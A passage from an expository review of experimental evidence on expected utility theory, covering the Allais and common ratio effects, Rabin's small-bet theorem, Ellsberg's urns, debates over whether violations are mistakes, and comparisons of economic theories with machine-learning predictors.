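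The size of the prizes matters too. Its effect is hard to separate from that of real money, since nobody runs experiments with real prizes of $5 million. But when Huck and Müller offered the Dutch public small hypothetical prizes, 78.8% of the answers fitted the theory, about the same as with small real prizes. So the size of the prizes probably matters more than whether they are real. With a top prize of about $28, few people have much reason to turn down B, and choosing both B and D fits the theory.

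Blavatskyy's 2013 experiment reversed the pattern by changing the odds. Allais's option B takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and gives 10 to the top prize and 1 to nothing, so C and D have similar chances of winning. Blavatskyy took 50 points and split them evenly, so C offered a 50% chance of the middle prize and D a 25% chance of the top one. With the chances now clearly different, far more people violated expected utility by choosing B and C than by choosing A and D.

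Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the Allais paradox is a fragile finding. They are right that the direction in which people depart from expected utility can change with the design of the experiment. But the reverse pattern contradicts the theory just as much, so a design that produces it isn't evidence that people obey expected utility.

### Weighting probabilities

Allais also devised a simpler example, now known as the common ratio effect. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a version of it in 1979. Most of their participants (80%) preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. If we set the utility of winning nothing at zero, this also divides both expected utilities by four, so it can't change which option has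 the higher expected utility.

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, replaces each probability with a decision weight. In the usual version, people give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones, so going from 80% to certainty feels like a big improvement while going from 20% to 25% does not. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, simulate such a chooser with the weighting formula

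w(p) = p^σ / (p^σ + (1−p)^σ)^(1/σ),

with σ = 0.7, and a value of x^0.8 for a prize of x dollars. We can apply their numbers to Kahneman and Tversky's choices. The value of $4,000 is 1.259 times that of $3,000, and an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.676. If we count the certain $3,000 as 1, the gamble is worth 0.676 × 1.259 = 0.851, so this chooser takes the sure thing. In the second choice, the 25% chance of $3,000 gets a weight of 0.293 and is worth 0.293. The 20% chance of $4,000 gets a weight of 0.256 and is worth 0.256 × 1.259 = 0.322, so now the chooser goes for the larger prize.

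The common ratio effect seems more robust than Allais's first example. Of the 143 designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues reviewed, 85 produced the effect, 43 showed no effect and 15 produced the reverse. But some economists doubt that these results reveal anything about people's preferences.

### How much of this is noise?

A man might truly prefer the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 25% chance of $3,000 in the second, but sometimes pick the wrong option by mistake. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so he'll make more mistakes in the second choice. If he picks the option he prefers 90% of the time in the first choice and 60% of the time in the second, he will show the common ratio pattern 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time and the reverse pattern only 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of the time. An experimenter would see a strong common ratio effect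 even though the man's preferences fit expected utility theory.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people to name amounts, such as the certain sum that would be just as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and the prize that, at a 25% chance, would be just as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. An expected-utility maximiser gives the same answer to both questions. If errors raise people's answers as often as they lower them, the errors should roughly cancel out across many people. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no systematic common ratio preference. The same participants also made ordinary choices between lotteries, where noise could produce a common ratio effect even in people whose valuations showed no sign of one.

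Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the conclusion depends on where the noise comes from. If people's tastes vary from moment to moment but always fit expected utility theory, then people should choose the sure $3,000 exactly as often as they choose the 25% chance of it, so the ordinary test is fair. If the noise instead comes from errors in judging utilities, the valuation test has its own bias, because those errors may not cancel out when they are converted into dollars through a curved utility function.

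McGranaghan and colleagues prefer to look only at what the majority chooses. Under expected utility, if more than half of the choices are for the sure $3,000, more than half should also be for the 25% chance of it. By this test, 41% of the 143 designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In their own data, the figures are 10% each.

The majority test works well for one person's errors, but most of these experiments pool many people who each chose once. Suppose that in a group of 100, 60 people mildly prefer the safer options and 40 strongly prefer the riskier ones. In the first choice, a small majority may pick the safer option. In the second, the 60 choose against their preference much more often than the 40, and the majority can switch to the riskier option even though everyone's preferences fit the theory.

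Both sides agree that the results depend heavily on which lotteries the experimenter picks. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated how someone who weights probabilities as prospect theory describes would choose in 3,645 pairs of choices, and only 383 pairs produced the common ratio effect. In all 383, the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average payout, because a distorted probability can change a person's choice only when she is close to indifferent. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of lotteries and reports regularities that fit neither expected utility theory nor any of its leading rivals. So noise probably accounts for part of the classic results, but the rest doesn't look like expected utility with errors added.

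### Small bets and total wealth

Economists usually explain people's dislike of risk by supposing that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that this explanation fails for small bets. Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever her wealth. If she maximises the expected utility of her total wealth, and extra dollars never become more valuable to her as she gets richer, then she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

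To see why, let r be the utility she would lose along with $100. Since she refuses the small bet, another $110 must be worth at most r to her. She would still refuse if she were $110 richer, so the second $110 can be worth no more than the last $100 of the first $110. Those last $100 are worth at most 10/11 of the whole, because later dollars are never worth more than earlier ones. So the second $110 is worth at most (10/11)r, the third at most (10/11)²r, and so on. All possible gains together are worth at most

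r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

Losses grow in the same way. Losing $110 costs her at least 1.1r, losing another $110 costs at least 1.1²r, and nine such losses, or $990, cost at least

r × (1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹) ≈ 14.9r.

Losing $1,000 would therefore hurt her more than any gain could help.

The theorem depends little on the assumption that she refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, which we never see anyone do. If she refuses it only at wealth levels within $10,000 of her present one, the same arithmetic still implies that she would turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2 million. Many people would refuse the small bet and gladly accept the large one.

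Several economists have replied that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of total wealth. They can be gains and losses instead. Suppose someone counts every lost dollar double. She will refuse a coin flip that risks $100 to win $110, since the loss counts as $200, but she will accept one that risks $1,000 to win $2,500. Rabin's argument doesn't apply to her, because it needs a single utility function that covers her choices at many different levels of wealth. So his theorem doesn't refute the independence axiom.

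Kahneman and Tversky asked one group of people to imagine receiving $1,000 and then choosing between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. They asked a second group to imagine receiving $2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. (I have put their amounts in dollars.) Both groups were choosing between ending up $1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $1,000 or $2,000 richer. Most of the first group took the certain amount, and most of the second group gambled. Expected utility can accommodate both answers if we assign utilities to gains and losses, but then we have to give up the idea that people rank the situations they might end up in. We also need to know what each person counts as a gain before we can test the theory.

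Prospect theory weights probabilities, and it also measures outcomes from a reference point, which is often what the person has now. It assumes that losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is known as loss aversion. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions with about 4,100 people in 19 countries. Most of the original patterns reappeared, though some were weaker, so the original results were probably not flukes or peculiar to the people who took part. But the new participants were also answering questions about hypothetical money, often with the same lotteries, so the replication is little evidence of how people would behave with other choices.

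### Budget tests of expected utility

Allais's choices are too narrow to show how closely someone fits the theory in general. Experiments in which people divide points between accounts are more useful because each person makes many choices. Suppose you pick 2 blue points and 4 red ones when you could have had 1 blue and 6 red, and each colour is equally likely to pay out. If you maximise expected utility, u(2) + u(4) must be at least u(1) + u(6), where u is the utility of each amount. In *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017) list every amount a participant chose, together with zero, and write an inequality like this for each combination of those amounts that the participant could have chosen. They prove that if utilities that increase with the amount can satisfy all the inequalities, some utility function defined over all amounts fits every choice.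 A computer can search for these utilities without anyone having to guess the function's shape.

They applied this method to three experiments, including the one with the Dutch panel. Allowing a CCEI as low as 0.9, more than 80% of participants passed GARP in the two experiments that used mainly undergraduates, and almost 60% did in the Dutch panel. Around half of those who passed also fitted expected utility with a similar allowance for error, which is roughly 40% of the students and 30% of the Dutch panel.

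In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested which axiom people break when their choices don't fit expected utility. Participants made 50 choices involving three accounts that were equally likely to pay out. Each person received three scores on the same scale as the CCEI. The first measures how nearly the choices fit any utility function. The second adds the requirement that a better chance of more money is always an improvement, which economists call monotonicity with respect to first-order stochastic dominance. Someone who always favours the blue account, even when red points are cheaper, fails this requirement. The third also adds independence, so it measures how nearly the choices fit expected utility.

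| What the choices must fit | Share scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Some utility function | 63.1% |
| A utility function that respects better odds | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 16.1% |

Most of the 83.9% of participants who fall short of expected utility at this threshold fail one of the two requirements that come before independence. About 37% of all participants fit no utility function, another 35% fail the requirement to prefer better odds, and only 12% fail on independence alone. Dembo and colleagues found that, for 85.1% of participants, the departure from the first two requirements was larger than the further departure from expected utility.

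This is a problem for the theories that economists developed in response to Allais. Most of them, including the later version of prospect theory, relax independence but keep a consistent ordering and the preference for better odds, so they can't explain most of these failures either. Theories that allow cyclical preferences do no better. They predict that some people's choices will form longer cycles even though no two choices conflict, but Dembo and colleagues found no participant whose only violations were of this kind.

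I would be careful about concluding that people respect independence. Each score includes the requirements of the one before, so if a participant chooses erratically, their score is already low and adding the last axiom can't lower it much. And because the three accounts were equally likely, nobody faced a 1% chance of missing out on a fortune. The experiment shows that in investment choices that look like everyday ones, violations of independence are a minor problem and plain inconsistency is a much bigger one.

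### When nobody knows the odds

In all these examples people know the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg used thought experiments about urns to challenge Savage's version of the theory, in which people supply probabilities of their own. In one of them, an urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn at random:

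- First choice: bet on red, or bet on black.
- Second choice: bet on "red or yellow", or bet on "black or yellow".

Many people bet on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second, because they know their chances of winning those bets (30 in 90 and 60 in 90). But under expected utility, the first bet implies that they think red is more likely than black, while the second implies that they think "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore that black is more likely than red. Changing the utilities can't remove this contradiction, since every bet has the same prize. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

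One explanation for how people answer Ellsberg's questions is that they consider a range of possible probabilities and judge each option by the worst of them, a rule known as maxmin expected utility. Under this rule a bet on black might be worthless, since there may be no black balls, while a bet on "black or yellow" is safe. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested the rule by having students and a sample of American adults divide money between accounts whose odds they didn't know. Most participants' choices fitted some utility function, but the vast majority didn't fit Savage's theory, and only one participant's choices fitted the maxmin rule without also fitting Savage's theory. How far people departed from Savage's theory was unrelated to their answers to Ellsberg's questions.

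Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ambiguity aversion, using a more lenient test. They analysed an experiment with 154 participants and three accounts. One account had a known one-in-three chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in unknown proportions. Only 20 participants' choices fitted some utility function perfectly, and nobody's fitted expected utility perfectly. With the usual allowance for error, people came about as close to expected utility as they had in the experiment with known odds. But rival theories improved the fit more this time. Only 28.6% of participants scored above 0.9 for expected utility, compared with 50% when the researchers gave each person the better-fitting of two alternatives: a rule that puts extra weight on the worst or the best case, and a looser theory on which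 people have definite probabilities but needn't obey independence. Of the participants, 42.9% were closer to the first and 44.8% to the second.

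## When people break the axioms, are they making mistakes?

At a symposium in Paris in 1952, Allais put a version of his two choices to Leonard Savage, whose answers broke his own sure-thing principle. Under this axiom, a close relative of independence, outcomes that two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. When Savage thought the problem over, he reversed one of his answers, and he later wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais didn't think the original answers were an error, because he believed a reasonable person could understand the axiom and still decline to follow it.

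If most people who break the axioms are like Savage, expected utility could still describe what they are trying to do, just as arithmetic describes what a waiter is trying to do when he adds up a bill wrongly. If most are like Allais, it doesn't describe even their aims. The answer also matters for revealed preference. If a shopper may have picked apples over oranges by mistake, we can't infer what she prefers from her choices alone, as the economist Kirby Nielsen pointed out in a Caltech article.

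### Asking people to think again

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make Allais's choices with imaginary money. Those who had broken the axiom then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's answer. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common response.

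Researchers have since repeated this test with 147 people and real money. At first, 87 obeyed the sure-thing principle, and after reading the arguments, 86 did. But many people had changed their minds. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 switched to obeying it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to the Allais pattern after reading Allais's.

So a change of mind after one argument is weak evidence that the first answer was a mistake. Some of these people may have corrected an error, and others may have followed whatever they had just read. The arguments clearly changed which violations people made. Before reading them, people who violated the axiom split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse. Afterwards, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and only 11 the reverse. Nobody had offered an argument for the reverse pattern, and it's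 hard to think of one, so most people who showed it probably had made a mistake. The Allais pattern looks less like a mistake, since 17 people chose it both before and after they read the case against it.

### Letting people pick their own axioms

People feel some pressure to agree with an experimenter's argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce this pressure by asking people in advance which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a pattern of coloured circles, each standing for an unknown lottery. For transitivity, the pattern showed that if you chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for you. Participants decided whether to let the rule make that choice or make it themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their pay, so endorsing a rule they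 disliked could cost them money.

On average, about 85% of participants endorsed each of six standard rules. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a backwards version of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, we choose C over A". Only about 11% accepted these.

The participants then answered 33 lottery questions, which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, each participant saw every conflict between a rule she had endorsed and her choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave both as they were.

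| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer when a question comes back | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If A is your pick from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that both lotteries share, even if it changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
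| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the better odds | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or changed their choices but still broke the rule.)

Across all six rules, people changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it after understanding both the axiom and their choices. By this definition, nearly half of the violations were mistakes. The evidence for the first three rules in the table is good. The evidence for the fourth, which the Allais pattern breaks, is also fairly favourable, but it comes from a single question and 22 conflicts, and nobody had given these participants Allais's argument for breaking the rule.

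People were much less willing to change their choices to satisfy independence. This doesn't necessarily mean that they had rejected it on reflection, because they also left about half of the conflicts in the bottom row of the table alone. Those conflicts involved a rule against choosing worse odds of winning, which 90% of participants had endorsed and hardly anyone has a reason to break. They may not have understood the explanation, or they may have been tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to look at, people left 33% of the first ones alone and 65% of the last ones.

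A follow-up with 500 people online is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that people aim at independence. Three-quarters endorsed it and a quarter endorsed its backwards version. In conflicts with independence, people changed their choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. In conflicts with the backwards rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. Some people, it seems, will bring their choices into line with any rule they have accepted, including an absurd one. (The comparison isn't perfect, because those who accepted the backwards rule had also done worse on questions about the instructions.)

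The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped it 17% of the time. Among those who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. If enough thought led everyone to accept independence, we would expect the more reflective participants to adopt it more often.

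The design may also have encouraged people to change their answers. The screens showed people only choices that conflicted with a rule, which could suggest that something needed fixing, although the language was neutral and didn't favour changing the choices over dropping the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck never asked participants to reconsider choices that already fitted the rules, because they worried that the extra questions would tire people. So we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway. Someone who answers partly at random will sometimes move from a pair of choices that breaks a rule to a pair that fits it.

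### The same patterns without any risk

Another way to look for mistakes is to give people a problem that has a right answer. Suppose there are 100 boxes, of which 90 contain $25 and 10 are empty. In a lottery, you get the contents of one box drawn at random. In what the economist Ryan Oprea calls a "deterministic mirror" of that lottery, you get the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Someone who dislikes risk might reasonably value the lottery at $18, but valuing the mirror at anything except $22.50 is a mistake.

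In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked 184 people online to value a set of lotteries and their mirrors. With the lotteries, people showed the usual pattern that prospect theory explains by probability weighting. They paid too much for small chances of a gain and too little for large ones, and did the opposite with losses. This pattern was 97% as strong with the mirrors. Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong with the mirrors, although participants who showed it there had no possible loss to avoid. Only 14% of participants showed these patterns with the lotteries but not with the mirrors. People who made larger errors of this kind with mirrors also tended to depart further from the average payout with lotteries (correlation 0.62).

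Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to complexity, meaning the effort of combining many boxes into one value. He suspects that people used a rough rule of thumb instead of setting up the problem properly. He doesn't think they simply got the sums wrong, because the results hardly changed when he used four boxes instead of 100. When he ran the experiment on students at five times the stakes, the pattern of over- and undervaluing was weaker in both kinds of task. Among these students, the pattern was 82% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

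In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued that the experiment had mostly measured confusion, a case Simonsohn summarised on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error in the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, while the median valuations of the lotteries still followed prospect theory. About 21% of all participants also gave incoherent values, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

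Confusion could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a participant doesn't understand the task and picks an amount at random between $0 and $25. On average she will pick $12.50, which is $10 too much for a 10% share of $25 (worth $2.50) and $10 too little for a 90% share (worth $22.50). She isn't weighting anything, but she will appear to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, with both mirrors and lotteries.

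Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that he wrote those questions to teach people the rules, and that error rates fell sharply as people worked through them. He also showed that people who made no errors still misvalued the mirrors, on average, in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three-quarters of the departures from the correct value went that way, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was still strong.

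Both sides can be right about these numbers. In the group that made no errors, the typical person priced the mirrors correctly, and a minority made lopsided errors. But random answers would be lopsided too. The confused participant above would overvalue the 10% share nine times in ten, because most of the scale lies above $2.50. And someone who stops paying attention will probably do so for both lotteries and mirrors, which could explain the correlation. It's difficult to tell a rule of thumb from careless answering in data like these.

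Simple choices between two options avoid this problem, because random answers pull the results towards 50:50. The two experiments of this kind so far have produced conflicting results. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found in 2023 that people choose between mirrors almost exactly as they choose between lotteries. According to Data Colada, Wu found large differences. His participants took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when choosing between lotteries, but not when choosing between mirrors.

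As of 2026, the exchange has not settled how much of the older evidence comes from mistakes. Oprea has promised a fuller reply to a published version of the criticism. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, announced a further critique, about whether Oprea's method of asking for valuations gives people a clear enough reason to answer truthfully. The two sides are closer than they first appear. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denied rejecting prospect theory as a description of what people do, and Simonsohn agrees that experimenters have paid too little attention to errors. Even if Oprea's results hold up, people could both misjudge proportions of every kind, including probabilities, and have real attitudes to risk.

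### Not knowing what you want

In both of these accounts, a person who breaks the axioms has made a mistake. But she may also know that she is unsure what a gamble is worth to her. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people to value gambles and then to say how certain they were of what each gamble was worth to them. The less certain people were, the less their valuations changed with the odds, so they overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones more than others did. When Enke and Graeber made the problems more complex, people became less certain and their valuations moved further towards the middle.

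If you can't tell whether a gamble is worth $3 or $9 to you, it can be sensible to give an answer in between, because that limits how far off you can be. Such answers look like probability weighting, but they come from caution about one's own judgement. People also seem to know when their answers are unreliable, so economists can spot possible mistakes by asking them how sure they are. Economists were still arguing in 2026 about how reliable this method is. One worry is that some people may misread the question and report how likely they are to win the money.

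People who are unsure may also leave the decision to chance. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tested this in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017). They asked each question several times in a row and told participants beforehand that it would be repeated. Most participants still changed their answers to at least some questions. Forgetfulness can't explain this, and a change of taste could explain it only if tastes changed within seconds. Some participants paid to settle the choice with a coin flip.

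If a participant is paid for one answer drawn at random, then choosing A twice and B once gives her a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. An expected-utility maximiser never gains from this. If A has a utility of 10 and B a utility of 9, a coin toss between them is worth 9.5, so she should take A. If both have a utility of 10, the coin toss is also worth 10, and she has no reason to pay for it. Someone who pays for it is therefore breaking expected utility on purpose, unless she gets something else from it, such as relief from having to decide. Some people may want to hedge because they don't know which option they prefer, and others may have no ranking of the two.

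This doesn't quite fit with what Nielsen and Rehbeck found. Their participants overwhelmingly wanted to give the same answer whenever a question was repeated, and they usually corrected themselves when they hadn't. But the repeats were scattered among other questions, so many of the differences may have been slips. A person torn between two lotteries also loses little by making her answers match once she sees them side by side. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that their experiment can't detect a preference for randomising.

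### Which violations are mistakes?

The case that people are making mistakes is strongest when they choose erratically or accept worse odds. People endorse the rules against doing so, and nobody seriously defends breaking them. Participants who notice that they have answered the same question in two ways, or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, usually change their answers. Dembo and colleagues found that these basic failures account for most of the gap between people's investment choices and expected utility. So a large part of the theory's failure as a description is compatible with people trying and failing to be consistent. Deliberate randomising is an exception, because it can look like erratic choice in the data without being a mistake.

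The over- and undervaluing of odds is probably only partly a mistake. Confusion and uncertainty can both cause it, and how much they cause depends on how the experimenter asks the question. But even people who understand the task well enough to price the riskless version correctly still seem to do it to some extent with lotteries, and mistakes about complexity don't explain that part.

The idea that violations are correctable mistakes is weakest for independence. Most people like the axiom when they see it as a pattern of circles, but when it conflicts with their choices, they are far less willing to change those choices than they are with transitivity. In Allais's own problem, some people keep breaking the axiom after reading the case for it, and others start breaking it after reading the case against it. This is a problem for the claim that people aim to maximize expected utility, because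 a person can want consistency and better odds without accepting independence, as does someone whose choices follow a rival theory such as the later version of prospect theory.

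## How well does expected utility predict choices compared with its rivals?

Expected utility theory makes exact claims, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to refute it. The same is true of its rivals, including the later version of prospect theory. But these failures don't show how far off a theory's predictions usually are, or whether another theory predicts better. Friedman's defence of "as if" theories also depends on how well they predict compared with their rivals.

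### Scoring a theory on new choices

A fair comparison must test theories on choices that weren't used to fit them, because a theory with enough free parameters can match almost any set of choices, including the set's accidental features. Researchers therefore estimate the parameters, such as how sharply the utility function curves, from one part of the data and predict the rest. The average size of the mistakes in these predictions is the out-of-sample error. A common method is to split the data into ten parts and predict each part from the other nine.

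Even a perfect theory would make some errors, because people give different answers to the same question. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a score that allows for this:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

The naive error comes from some crude rule. The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible rule with the same information about each question. A theory scores 0 if it does no better than the crude rule and 1 if nothing could do better. (This has no connection with the completeness axiom.)

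Suppose half of a group say that a lottery ticket is worth $8 to them and the other half say $12. The best single prediction is $10, which is always off by $2, so its average squared error is 4. A crude rule that predicts $14 has an average squared error of (36 + 4)/2 = 20, and a theory that predicts $12 has one of (16 + 0)/2 = 8. The theory's completeness is the share of the possible reduction in error that it achieves, which is (20 − 8)/(20 − 4) = 0.75. Half of the theory's error was unavoidable, because even the best prediction has an error of 4.

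*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, applied the score to an experiment with 179 students in Zurich. The students stated the smallest certain sum they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. Each lottery had two possible outcomes, and half of the lotteries were over gains and half over losses. The naive rule predicted that the stated sum would equal the lottery's average payout.

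| Prediction rule | Free parameters | Out-of-sample error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 0 | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 1 | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory (later version) | 4 | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer to each lottery | 50 | 65.58 | 100% |

Expected utility did so badly because its best-fitting utility function was almost a straight line, so its predictions were close to the average payout. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler 2026) gives the example of a lottery with a 95% chance of 20 francs. The average payout is 19 francs, and fitted expected utility also predicts about 19, but the students' average answer was 15.16. A more curved utility function would have lowered this prediction, but also the predictions for long shots, which people tend to overvalue. Prospect theory can lower the first prediction and raise the second,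 because its fitted weights treat a 95% chance roughly like a 70% chance and a 5% chance roughly like a 10% chance. It predicts about 14 francs for the example lottery.

Expected utility still predicted choices less accurately than prospect theory when different groups of people could have different utility functions. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, and fitted each theory separately to each group. On the other 45 lotteries, expected utility had an error of about 87 and prospect theory about 57, while the lowest achievable error was about 55.

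These scores apply only to this experiment. Lotteries with two outcomes and a wide range of odds are good for showing how people weight probabilities, and prospect theory might do less well with more complicated gambles.

### Ten thousand choice problems

Influential papers on risky choice relied on a few dozen problems, which researchers had often picked because they thought expected utility would fail on them. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports people's choices in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Participants chose between two gambles in each problem and received a payment based on one of their choices.

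Earlier tests of this kind had to assume a formula for the utility function, so a poor result might have come from the formula rather than from expected utility theory. Peterson and colleagues used a neural network to find whatever utility curve predicted best, while keeping the rest of the theory. They then dropped the theory's assumptions step by step and measured how much the predictions improved on problems the network hadn't seen.

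| Model | What it allows | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Any utility curve and any weighting of probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility curves and two weightings, mixed to suit the problem | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any pattern at all | 84.81% |

Prospect theory's lead over expected utility is less than one percentage point here, but it was far larger in the Zurich experiment. One reason is that this test is coarser. A model only has to pick the more popular gamble, which is easy in many problems, whereas the Zurich test penalized a model according to how many francs its prediction was off. The problems also differed. Peterson and colleagues found that people overweighted small probabilities much less than in earlier studies of prospect theory, which they attributed partly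 to their wider range of problems.

Expected utility and prospect theory both assume that a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is. Dropping this assumption produced the largest improvement. The unconstrained network can let the value of one gamble depend on the other, and its success suggests that people often compare gambles directly instead of valuing each one separately.

The network is hard to interpret, so Peterson and colleagues looked for a simpler model that would predict nearly as well. Their "mixture of theories" has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that counts losses more heavily. It also has two ways of weighting probabilities, one that leaves them unchanged and one that inflates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve and each weighting to use. The largest and smallest payoffs and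 the variability of the payoffs best predicted how much the model relied on each curve. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble. The best interpretable model therefore still includes expected utility, as a description of how people treat some problems.

Theories designed by people usually beat the neural networks when the models had only as much data as earlier experiments had provided, but the order reversed with more data. A contest with a few hundred problems can therefore favour a good psychological theory over a machine-learning model that would win with thousands. This matters for the choice prediction competitions run by the psychologist Ido Erev and his colleagues, in which researchers' models have to predict choices in new problems. BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling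 Tools), from Erev's group, has been one of the strongest models in evaluations of this kind. It starts from each gamble's average payout, not its expected utility, and combines it with the results of four kinds of mental simulation. In Peterson and colleagues' comparison, BEAST beat every other model when data were scarce but fell behind the unconstrained network as the data grew.

### Predicting without explaining

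*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, describes Centaur, a large language model trained on the results of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models did, and that it also worked with new cover stories, modified tasks and entirely new domains.

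Other cognitive scientists quickly questioned how well Centaur can predict human behaviour, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), on the site Kritik Bakış. A general worry about language models is that they can score well by using statistical cues in the text while ignoring what the task is about. For instance, a participant's earlier answers may reveal a habit that helps predict the next one. If Centaur relied on such cues, its success at prediction would be real but would be poor evidence about how people make decisions.

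Predictions can be perfect without explaining anything. In the Zurich experiment, the best possible predictions came from a table of the students' average answers to the 50 lotteries. The table gives no reason for any of these answers and can't be used to predict the answer to a 51st lottery. Expected utility could at least be an explanation, because in the theory a person's utility function stays the same when the question changes. That is why we could use Ruth's first answer to predict which ticket she would choose. If we need a new utility function for each kind of lottery, expected utility has failed as an explanation, even if each function fits the choices well.

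A black-box model can still help researchers find explanations by showing how much is left to explain. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find problems in one task where a simpler model mispredicted people's choices. They then designed a model that takes a weighted average of two rules of thumb, and it predicted choices in that task as well as Centaur did.

### Do flexible models keep their lead in new settings?

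Economists often defend simple theories by arguing that a flexible algorithm may predict better on the data it was trained on, but a theory that captures something general will predict better elsewhere. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Participants had all stated the guaranteed sum they considered worth as much as each of various lotteries. The paper compared expected utility and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

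When the training and test data came from the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were fairly small. On average, expected utility's error was 21% larger than the random forest's, and prospect theory's was 6% larger.

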